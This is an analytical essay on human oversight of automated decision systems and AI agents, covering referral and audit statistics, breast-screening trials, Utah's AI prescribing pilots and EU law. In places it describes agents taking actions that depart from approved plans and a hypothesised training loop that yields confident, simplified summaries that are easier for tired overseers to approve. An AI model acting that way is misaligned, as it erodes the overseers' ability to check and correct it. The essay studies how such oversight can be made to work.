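| Cases where the system is unsure or the stakes are high | Errors in borderline or unusual cases | Confident errors in cases that look routine |
| An agent's plan, before it starts | A wrong aim or a dangerous method | Actions that depart from the plan |
| A random sample of finished decisions | Common faults, including confident ones | Rare disasters, and any harm done before the audit |
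| Totals and trends | Drift, and patterns across many decisions | Errors that are few or that cancel out |

### Referring the doubtful cases

In selective referral, software decides most cases alone and passes the rest to a person. This can make a harmful reviewer useful. The reviewer who corrected 60% of wrong decisions and overturned 2% of right ones raised the number of errors from 200 to 276 when she checked all 10,000 decisions. Suppose the software refers only its 1,000 least confident decisions, and these contain 120 of the 200 errors. She then corrects 72 errors and overturns about 18 right decisions, which leaves about 146 errors in total, and she checks only a tenth as many decisions.

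The system made the remaining 80 errors with high confidence and nobody reviews them, so hiring better reviewers would not reduce them. The agency could refer more cases for review, but the system would have decided most of the extra cases correctly.

Breast screening shows how common confident errors can be. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. AI software had scored the original images for risk from 1 to 10. Nineteen of the cancers had low scores (1 to 7) and ten had intermediate scores (8 or 9), so a rule that referred only scores of 10 would have missed 29 of the 46. However, radiologists who reviewed the 19 low-scoring cases classed 12 as true negatives, so another reader would probably have missed those too. In a smaller group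 of patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* found that the AI gave an elevated score to only one of 18 missed cancers.

Referring cases by their stakes avoids relying on the software's confidence. The agency could send every suspension that affects a household with children to a caseworker, whatever the score. But the software must be able to identify which cases have high stakes. A rule that sent every proposed strike on a school to a lawyer would not have helped in Minab, because the database listed the school as a military site.

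### Approving the plan

If an agent needs 50 actions to finish a task, a user with five minutes can spend six seconds reviewing each action or all five minutes reviewing the plan. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than individual requests, which suggests that they read the plans.

However, a plan only describes what the agent should do next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later behaviour. If an agent carries out each approved plan in 20 actions, and each action has an independent 2% chance of departing from the plan, about a third of the plans will lead to at least one action that nobody approved (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

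Software can compare each action with the plan and stop the agent when they differ. This works only if the plan is specific, since "tidy up the database" permits almost anything. Even a specific plan can rest on a mistake that becomes visible only halfway through, such as when a folder turns out to hold somebody else's files.

### Auditing a random sample

The 3/*n* rule for clean test records also tells an auditor how many decisions to sample. A fault that affects 1% of decisions has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in 300 random cases. This chance barely depends on the total number of decisions, provided the sample is a small part of them. The exact figure is 95.3% if the system makes ten thousand decisions and 95.1% if it makes ten million. An organisation that grows a thousandfold therefore doesn't need a larger sample to discover the fault, but it does need to draw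 the sample sooner, because the same fault now affects 100,000 decisions instead of 100.

The agency should randomly sample the cases that nobody referred, because random selection is as likely to catch a confident error as any other. In the example above, 80 of these 9,000 decisions are errors, and a sample of 300 has about a 93% chance of including at least one error.

The auditor also has to recognise the error. If she notices only 60% of the errors she looks at, she needs about 500 cases instead of 300 for a 95% chance of noticing a fault that affects 1% of cases. A single error gives little information about how common the fault is, so she should check a larger sample after finding the first one.

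A general sample can miss a fault confined to a small group. Suppose that one claimant in twenty has irregular pay and that the software gets 10% of their cases wrong. Only 0.5% of all decisions have this fault, and a random sample of 300 cases has a 78% chance of including one. A separate sample of 30 claimants with irregular pay has a 96% chance. Sampling known risk groups separately takes far fewer reviews than enlarging the whole audit, but somebody first has to suspect that the group is at risk.

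### Rare disasters and permanent harm

The number of decisions a system makes starts to matter when the danger is a single disastrous decision. If one such decision is hidden among 10,000, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require 9,500 reviews. If a fault affects one decision in a million, an auditor would need to review about 3 million random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it, which would take 150,000 hours at three minutes per case.

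Audits also come after the decision. Suppose the agency's software makes 10,000 decisions a week, 1% of them wrong, and the agency audits 30 cases a week. Auditing 300 cases takes ten weeks, during which the software makes about 1,000 wrong decisions. The agency can pay back money it withheld, but it cannot undo an eviction. Similarly, if an agent deletes an archive that has no backup, an audit can only help prevent later deletions. Irreversible actions like these need a limit or a reviewer that can stop each one before it happens.

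Sampling can still help with rare disasters if the auditor looks for a more common condition that makes them possible. Nobody could audit enough air strikes to estimate how often one hits a school. But if a tenth of all target records were overdue for review, a sample of 30 would include at least one 96% of the time.

### Watching totals

Some faults can't be seen in any single case. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its mammography AI on live cases at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, the images differed enough from those in the earlier study that the thresholds had to be reset. A radiologist looking at one patient's score could hardly have noticed this. Totals also revealed the pattern in the earlier example, where an agent kept declining students' meeting requests.

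Small faults are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the agency's software normally flags 300 of 10,000 claimants a month, the number will typically vary by about 17 through chance alone, so an extra 10 wrong flags would not stand out the way an extra 100 would.

Errors can also cancel out. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one screening program on 200 interval cancers. The older version put 90 in the high-risk group and the newer one put 89 there, so a manager watching only the total would have seen almost no change. But 24 cancers had dropped out of the group and 23 others had entered it. If the program decided who got a second reader, the update would have changed that decision for nearly a quarter of these patients.

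### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

Sweden's MASAI trial, which compared breast screening with and without AI support, also tested a way to allocate radiologists' attention on a large scale. In the AI group, software decided whether one radiologist or the usual two would read each image.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw every score. For scores of 8 and above, they first looked at the examination without marks, then could see marks on suspicious areas. For the roughly 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they were instructed to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

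Lång and colleagues tried to make use of automation bias in the trial. They expected a high score to make readers more vigilant and a low score to make them less likely to raise a false alarm. The table shows where the cancers were among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group.

| Score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
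| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Second readings therefore went to the 7% of women who had 85% of the detected cancers. In the full trial, with about 53,000 women in each group, radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the standard group. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

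In the latest results, from January 2026, interval cancers were slightly rarer with AI. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* described this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give a plausible range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to show that the AI arrangement did not produce over 20% more of them, and the trial narrowly met that aim.

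Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers known by the end of follow-up, against 73.8% with standard reading. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its benefit to patients is less clear. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would have been found after that, if at all. Some may be dangerous tumours caught early, but others may never have caused illness, and finding those exposes women to needless treatment. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, against 45 in the standard group. About half of the increase was in high-grade cancers, which are more likely to cause illness.

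The trial changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the second reader from that of the scores and marks. It used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and nearly all of its 16 radiologists were experienced. Jessie Gommers said the study does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*.

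A radiologist still read every image in MASAI, so the trial did not test what happens if nobody reads the low-risk ones. At the 50 images an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, reading the images scored 1 to 7 took radiologists about 600 hours and found six cancers. A Norwegian team has proposed that radiologists read only the images that AI rates as high-risk. Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that on past cases this would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. That is close to the share in MASAI, where six of the 244 cancers found had scores of 1 to 7. A health service would have to decide whether radiologists could save more lives by using those hours elsewhere. It would also need another way to recall women who report symptoms such as a lump, since these led to a quarter of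 the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9.

### Planted threats at the airport

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners.

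Threat image projection addresses this by adding fake threats to real work. The X-ray machine inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. It then displays a message that the threat was artificial if the screener presses the alarm button, or that the screener missed it if they don't. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get the immediate feedback that recruiters and radiologists lack. The airport can also measure *d*, the share of threats that screeners catch.

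Threat image projection, like any test with planted errors, needs many cases to measure performance precisely. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, recommended pooling data over time and using a large, representative library of threats. They also advised accounting for the difficulty of each image, since one screener may by chance get harder bags than another.

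The measurement covers only the kinds of threat in the library, and screeners may learn to recognise its pictures. The laboratory results make it plausible that planted images also help screeners find real weapons, but this is much harder to prove, because real weapons are rare and nobody can count the ones that got through.

Mitchell and colleagues propose the same method for AI agents, which they call "canaries". A deployer would plant known errors in an agent's output and, if the overseer missed one, give them a break, a different task or more training. The welfare agency could plant wrong fraud flags among real ones, as long as its software withdrew them before any letter went out.

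### Loosening review in stages: Utah

An organisation may want to reduce human review as it gains experience with a system. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

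These thresholds are numbers of patients, so they determine how much evidence the pilot can collect. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 patients without an error would still be compatible with an error rate of 3%, and 500 with a rate of 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for a mild skin cream that a patient can stop using, but they would be far too high for a drug that could kill.

A physician who approves a proposed prescription has already seen the AI's answer, so her approval may reflect automation bias. Before the first step, it would be better to have physicians prescribe for some patients without seeing the AI's proposal, and to plant a few unsuitable prescriptions among the proposals they do see. A low rate of disagreement would then be stronger evidence that the AI's prescriptions are suitable.

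The move from full review to a weekly sample should depend on patient outcomes. A skin reaction may take weeks to appear, and a patient whose rash was not acne may return only after the treatment has failed. The sample also needs a defined size, since a physician who reviews 20 patients a week will need 15 weeks to reach 300. The pilot should return to an earlier stage after a serious error or a software update.

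Utah had already approved a pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and that about 10% of later ones are randomly reviewed. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* also describes an intermediate stage, in which physicians review 1,000 cases afterwards. Counting each drug class separately is sensible, because good results with one class are little evidence about another. A fixed percentage makes less sense, because the number of reviews then depends on the volume of renewals. At 50 renewals a week, 10% is five reviews, so reaching 300 would take more than a year. At 50,000, it is 5,000 reviews, far more than anyone needs to detect a common fault.

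The evidence for the Doctronic pilot included company data in which the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors refuse a renewal. If they approve 99% of routine requests, software that approved everything would also match them 99% of the time. The most important cases are those a doctor would have refused.

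### Who watches what

People who handle individual cases rarely see the totals, so these jobs usually fall to different people. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. At the welfare agency, a caseworker would handle referred flags in the real-time layer. In the systemic layer, an analyst would run the random audits and watch the totals, and could change the software or the caseworkers' instructions. In the compliance layer, a compliance officer would check that the agency met its legal duties and could order changes if it did not.

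People in every layer repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They need both the right information and the power to act on it, as in the account of Sterz and colleagues. A caseworker who sees three wrong flags caused by back pay has the information but cannot change the rule. People therefore need a way to pass problems between layers, such as a report that the analyst has to answer.

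Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example showed that two people shared the oversight role, so each might leave a problem to the other. The template can expose such gaps on paper, but nobody has yet measured whether organisations that use it cause less harm.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

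Audits also depend on people who are willing to keep doing them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. After about two months, the researchers changed the interface, and the tutors used the new version for roughly three weeks.

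| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | Tutors valued it most, along with peer sharing, and found the work more stimulating |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Tutors wanted them more often |
| One revision of the assistant, based on tutors' feedback | It made the purpose clearer, but tutors wanted continual changes |
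| Saving a conversation for later | Little discussed; one tutor used it to prepare talks with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Some tutors used them for more targeted corrections, but students could not reply |

Tutors still found the work repetitive and were unsure whether their comments mattered. The study had eight participants, no comparison group and no count of errors caught, so it cannot show that any change made oversight more effective. It does describe in detail how reviewers with a manageable workload can come to feel that their work is pointless when they don't see what it achieves.

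The popular filter makes auditing harder because when tutors choose their own conversations, their reviews are no longer a random sample, and nobody can use them to estimate how often the assistant goes wrong. In the grading workshops of Faas and colleagues, some participants looked for the AI's weak points or borderline answers, but others chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. A reasonable compromise would be to assign some conversations at random and let tutors choose the rest.

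The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and one noticed that they had treated a behaviour as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. No interface can settle what counts as an error, so someone in charge has to define it before reviewers can count errors.

### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents weaken people's ability to oversee them. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging a rapid stream of actions, so she starts to approve them without thinking. As the agent does more of the work, she gets less practice and loses some of the skill she needs to spot mistakes. If developers then treat her approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the next agent may produce confident, simplified summaries that are even easier to approve.

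The evidence for these steps is uneven. Approval fatigue is well supported. The evidence for skill loss comes from other kinds of automation, with early support from the Polish colonoscopy study, and much of the direct evidence about agents is self-reported. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility. It is a plausible example of Goodhart's law, but they do not show that it has happened in a deployed agent.

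Mitchell and colleagues give two replies to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while they are under way. That difference makes oversight harder, but people may still be able to learn it. Their second reply, that agents are changing faster than people can adapt, is stronger because skill at spotting last year's errors may not help with this year's.

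Their paper lists remedies for developers and employers but tests none of them. Other studies have tested some of these, or something close.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record a view before seeing the answer | Tested, with mixed results: it reduced overreliance with meal pictures but did not help with heart sounds |
| Let the user decide when to see the answer | Tested with meal pictures, where it reduced overreliance |
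| Let software check what needs no judgment | Tested in coding, where a classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did |
| Limit what the agent may do without approval | Tested with rules that users wrote, which blocked fewer unrequested actions than case-by-case decisions |
| Group related actions into one review | Untested in the studies above, though the tutors asked for something similar |
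| Plant known errors | Used in airports; tried in coding as a one-off measurement |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more evidence when stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
| Track whether the agent's style changes as the user tires | New proposal, untested |
| Train people to evaluate AI output | Trained physicians still followed wrong advice; the trial had no untrained group |
| Practise regularly without AI | Not yet shown to protect oversight |
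| Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Based on research into fatigue; no test with agents in the paper |
| Remove output targets, and separate overseers from those who gain by approval | Based on arguments about incentives; no test with agents in the paper |

Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that the measures may become targets. A caseworker who knows that her manager counts the minutes she spends on each file can leave it open for longer.

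Many of these remedies also use up the review time they are meant to protect. The agency's two caseworkers can review 210 files a week. If they assess 20 of those without seeing the score, to keep in practice, and receive 10 planted errors and 30 random files the software would not have referred, 150 are left for referrals, so the software can refer no more than 30 cases a day. No study has established the best split, but an agency that gives all 210 places to referrals will never learn how many confident errors its software makes.

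## What does the law require, and who answers for failures?

The European Union has two main laws on automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, governs how providers build AI systems and how deployers use them. Most of its oversight rules concern "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of AI in hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits. A welfare agency's fraud score would probably count as high-risk if it uses AI. Neither law specifies how the agency should divide its 210 weekly reviews between referred cases, random files and planted errors.

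### What the provider must do before release

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must therefore plan for operational intervention during design. A system may have either or both of the two kinds of measure described in Article 14(3). The provider builds the first kind into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that won't accept a signature until the caseworker has opened the payslips. The provider identifies the second kind before release and the deployer carries it out, such as a second check on every household with children.

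Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean for a caseworker |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the score is unreliable for people with irregular pay |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that seeing the number 83 may sway her before she opens the file |
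| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether 83 is a probability of fraud or only a ranking |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can cancel a flag and have the money restored |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | She can stop all suspensions while benefits go on being paid |

Under the requirement in the second row, the system must come in a form that helps people stay aware of automation bias, but nobody has to show that those people resist it. Even 20 hours of AI training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from this bias.

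Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd to a database). The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer adds little. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In those settings a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the exception may remove the second reviewer where a mistake does most harm.

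Human oversight is meant to deal with the risks that remain after the provider has done everything else. *Article 9* requires the provider first to remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then to add controls for the risks it cannot remove, and then to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The international panel on the Boeing 737 MAX wanted much the same order. The provider must also test the system before release against measures and probability thresholds defined in advance, so it can't choose a pass mark to fit the results. But the Act leaves the choice of thresholds to the provider, which can still set lenient ones.

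*Article 15* requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. This gives the deployer an estimate of the system's error rate, but not of how well the deployer's staff will correct the errors. The same article covers feedback loops, in which a system keeps learning from its own biased outputs. If the agency investigates only the people its software flags, it will find fraud mainly among people like them, and the software will learn to flag more such people.

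Before most stand-alone high-risk systems go on the market, the provider itself must assess whether they meet these requirements. *Article 43*, as originally adopted, reserves assessment by an outside body for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it under other laws. Amendments in July 2026 changed parts of the article, but the new list of specialisms for outside assessors still includes only biometrics among the stand-alone categories. The provider of the fraud score would therefore assess its own system, and would have to do so again after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning, changes that the provider had planned and documented at the first assessment would not require a new one.

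### What the deployer must do

*Article 26* requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must also tell claimants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

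The agency must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the system flags a claimant in March, an auditor will still have the logs in June, but they may be gone if the claimant first complains a year later.

Article 26 sets no minimum time per case. If a surge in flags leaves caseworkers about two minutes for each, the agency may be failing to give them "necessary support", but an authority or a court would have to decide that. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the July amendments relaxed a separate duty on staff training. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee a particular level of it. The competence requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

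### Later deadlines and an unfinished standard

The duties in Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or benefits |
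| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use |

The duties do not apply to a private company's system that is already in use on the relevant date, unless its design later changes significantly. An employer that installs hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep it for years without complying. The employer would also have a reason to avoid redesigning it, even where a redesign would make it safer.

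The amending regulation lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into specifications that a provider can follow. According to the European Commission, once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement unless the authorities prove otherwise. The first such standard for the AI Act covers quality management. The European standards bodies announced it in July (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026), and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

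The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is at an earlier stage. In March 2026, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry by Serbia's standards institute, ISS, still gave its title as "Transparency and human oversight". Transparency has since moved to a separate part. Germany's standards institute published the draft on 7 August as "Human oversight" and took public comments until 7 October. If the consultation goes well, the draft may become a standard quickly, because CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have decided that they can skip the usual formal vote on AI standards and leave comments for the next edition (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)).

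The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on several problems that Article 14 leaves open: how fast a person must react, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, overload, and the independence of biometric reviewers. Another clause is headed "Testing for automation bias". If the final version requires providers to run such tests on realistic cases and report the results, it will add much more protection than the duty in Article 14(4) to keep people aware of the bias.

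### When a signature does not count

Article 22 of the GDPR applies now, whether or not the software uses AI. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024), a legal analysis, interprets it as a general ban on decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

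Having a caseworker sign every suspension does not by itself exempt the agency from the ban in Article 22. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if the person has the authority and competence to change it and considers other information besides the software's output. A caseworker who sees the number 83, has no payslips and signs within seconds does not meet these requirements, even if her job title gives her authority. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) applies the same components to human intervention after an automated decision, so the agency cannot make up for a token signature by offering an equally superficial appeal.

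The EU's highest court went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it merely supplied scores, while banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, had supposedly made no decision.

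The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judgment does not define how much reliance is "strong". Still, a provider can no longer assume that human involvement later in the process exempts its scores from the rule. If the agency's caseworkers suspended nearly everyone above 80, the company that calculates the score might legally be making the decision.

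Levitina points out that adding a genuine human reviewer takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which removes the specific right to contest it. An organisation that reads the GDPR narrowly may also decide it need not tell people about the software. The claimant then has fewer rights because a person was involved, even if that person made the decision worse.

Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, fills part of this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, so it would still apply if a caseworker signed the decision. The claimant could ask for a clear explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. An essay published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps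 with the GDPR. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations that enable people to challenge the decision. For the claimant with back pay, such an explanation would be "your declared income did not match your tax record for March" rather than "an automated risk assessment contributed to the outcome".

### Britain and the American states

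The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions before it lets software decide alone, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It must still tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision with no "meaningful human involvement" counts as automated, so a token signature does not avoid these rules in Britain either. The main difference from the EU, where a person must normally be involved before the decision, is that in Britain the affected person often has to ask for human intervention afterwards.

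In the United States, Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building rules for their public agencies based on inventories of AI systems, impact assessments, central governance and human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, welcomes these laws but warns that policymakers may confuse human presence with human judgment. In his research, systems that gave people direct answers were associated with growing reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on them later missed even obvious errors. He recommends that agencies test whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system. A requirement to run such tests is harder to meet in name only than a requirement that a human review each decision.

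### Green's case against oversight policies

The best-known argument against relying on human oversight laws is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some required that a person be able to override the software, and some required "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that all these policies depend on the assumption that people can tell good outputs from bad ones and will override the bad ones. He reviews the evidence and concludes that people mostly can't do this reliably. They follow wrong advice, and when they do override a system, they often make the result worse or introduce biases of their own. If he is right, the policies do not provide the protection they are supposed to provide.

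He next argues that the policies do harm. A promise of human oversight reassures legislators, courts and the public, so agencies can adopt flawed systems that would otherwise meet more resistance. It also shifts responsibility from the people who chose and built the system to the front-line worker who was supposed to catch its mistakes. An oversight policy could leave the public worse off than no policy, because without one the agency would have to defend the system itself.

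The premise about human ability is well supported as a generalisation, but it has exceptions. The Allegheny hotline workers resisted faulty scores when they had information the software lacked, and a warning light helped physicians find wrong advice. Green should therefore conclude only that agencies cannot assume oversight works, not that it never does.

The claim that oversight legitimises bad systems is harder to test, since nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the policy. Courts have provided at least one clear example of the reasoning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a judge to consider a reoffending score from a secret formula at sentencing, partly because the judge kept discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. If judges tend to follow such scores, that discretion protects defendants less than the court supposed.

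Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved this justification. The AI Act does part of this by requiring providers to test high-risk systems before release. But most providers assess themselves, no elected body has to approve, and Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

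One objection to Green's rule is that testing reviewers at a realistic error rate can take 125 hours, and a town council with thirty minor tools cannot do that for each one. The rule would have to require less testing for lower-stakes systems, which gives agencies room to argue that their own system is a minor one. Voters can also support a harsh fraud detector because they dislike the people it flags, so public approval may fail as a safeguard.

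A more serious objection is that requiring proof only from the new system favours the old procedure. An agency that rejects an algorithm goes back to that procedure, which may be slower and more biased and which probably nobody ever tested. To meet this objection, an agency could give the same planted errors to staff who work with the system and staff who work without it, and include both results in its justification. This change is consistent with Green's argument, since he objects to agencies that present no evidence.

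### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, the design of displays or automation had shaped what the operators did, but public accounts focused on the operators' errors.

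The test car in Tempe is a later example. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) report in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that the software first alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before impact. A person needs about that long just to react. The operator alone faced charges, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. No court examined Uber's decision to remove the second crew member. But Uber did settle privately with the victim's family, so Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they write that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any way.

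Even on Elish's account, the operator is partly to blame, because she could have seen the danger by watching the road. But it is unfair to treat her lapse as the whole explanation when Uber had arranged the work so that a single ordinary lapse could kill someone.

The AI Act gives some protection against this, because Articles 14 and 26 place duties on providers and deployers. Neither article makes the individual overseer liable for missing an error. The overseer may still be liable under ordinary criminal or negligence law, and an employer can discipline a caseworker whatever the Act requires of the agency.

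### A formal account of human involvement

Chiodo and colleagues want the law to distinguish more precisely between kinds of human involvement. They model an automated system as an oracle machine, which in the theory of computation is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here, the outside source is a person. A question counts as "real" only if different answers leave the program with different sets of possible results. Pressing an emergency stop does not count as an answer, because it ends the run with no result.

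This gives three main arrangements, which correspond to standard categories in the theory.

| Arrangement | What the person contributes | Example at the agency | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring (a total function) | No real answers: the person can only let the process finish or stop it | The caseworker signs or refuses a suspension | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage to refuse |
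| Endpoint action (a many-one reduction) | One real answer at the end, which becomes the result | The caseworker chooses between full suspension, part payment and a further wait | A confusing screen, or one biased judgment with no backup |
| Involved interaction (a Turing reduction) | Several real answers along the way | The caseworker marks some wages as back pay, and the software recalculates and asks about the remaining gap | Unclear roles, accumulated fatigue, many answers that change little |

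The definition of a real question can be used to identify one kind of token involvement. If the software makes the caseworker tick twenty boxes but every combination leads to the same possible outcomes, she has contributed nothing. Proving this can be hard, because an investigator has to trace every path through the program. The mathematics also leaves out human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of 1,048,576 options, but a person can realistically answer only the questions.

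The three categories do not correspond to the distinction between being in and on the loop. A caseworker whose signature is necessary for a suspension is in the loop, but Chiodo and colleagues classify her as a trivial monitor because she can only accept or refuse. Her refusal still matters to the claimant because it keeps the claimant's rent paid. The formal account ranks arrangements by how much a person can shape the computation, which is a poor guide to their importance when stopping is the right correction.

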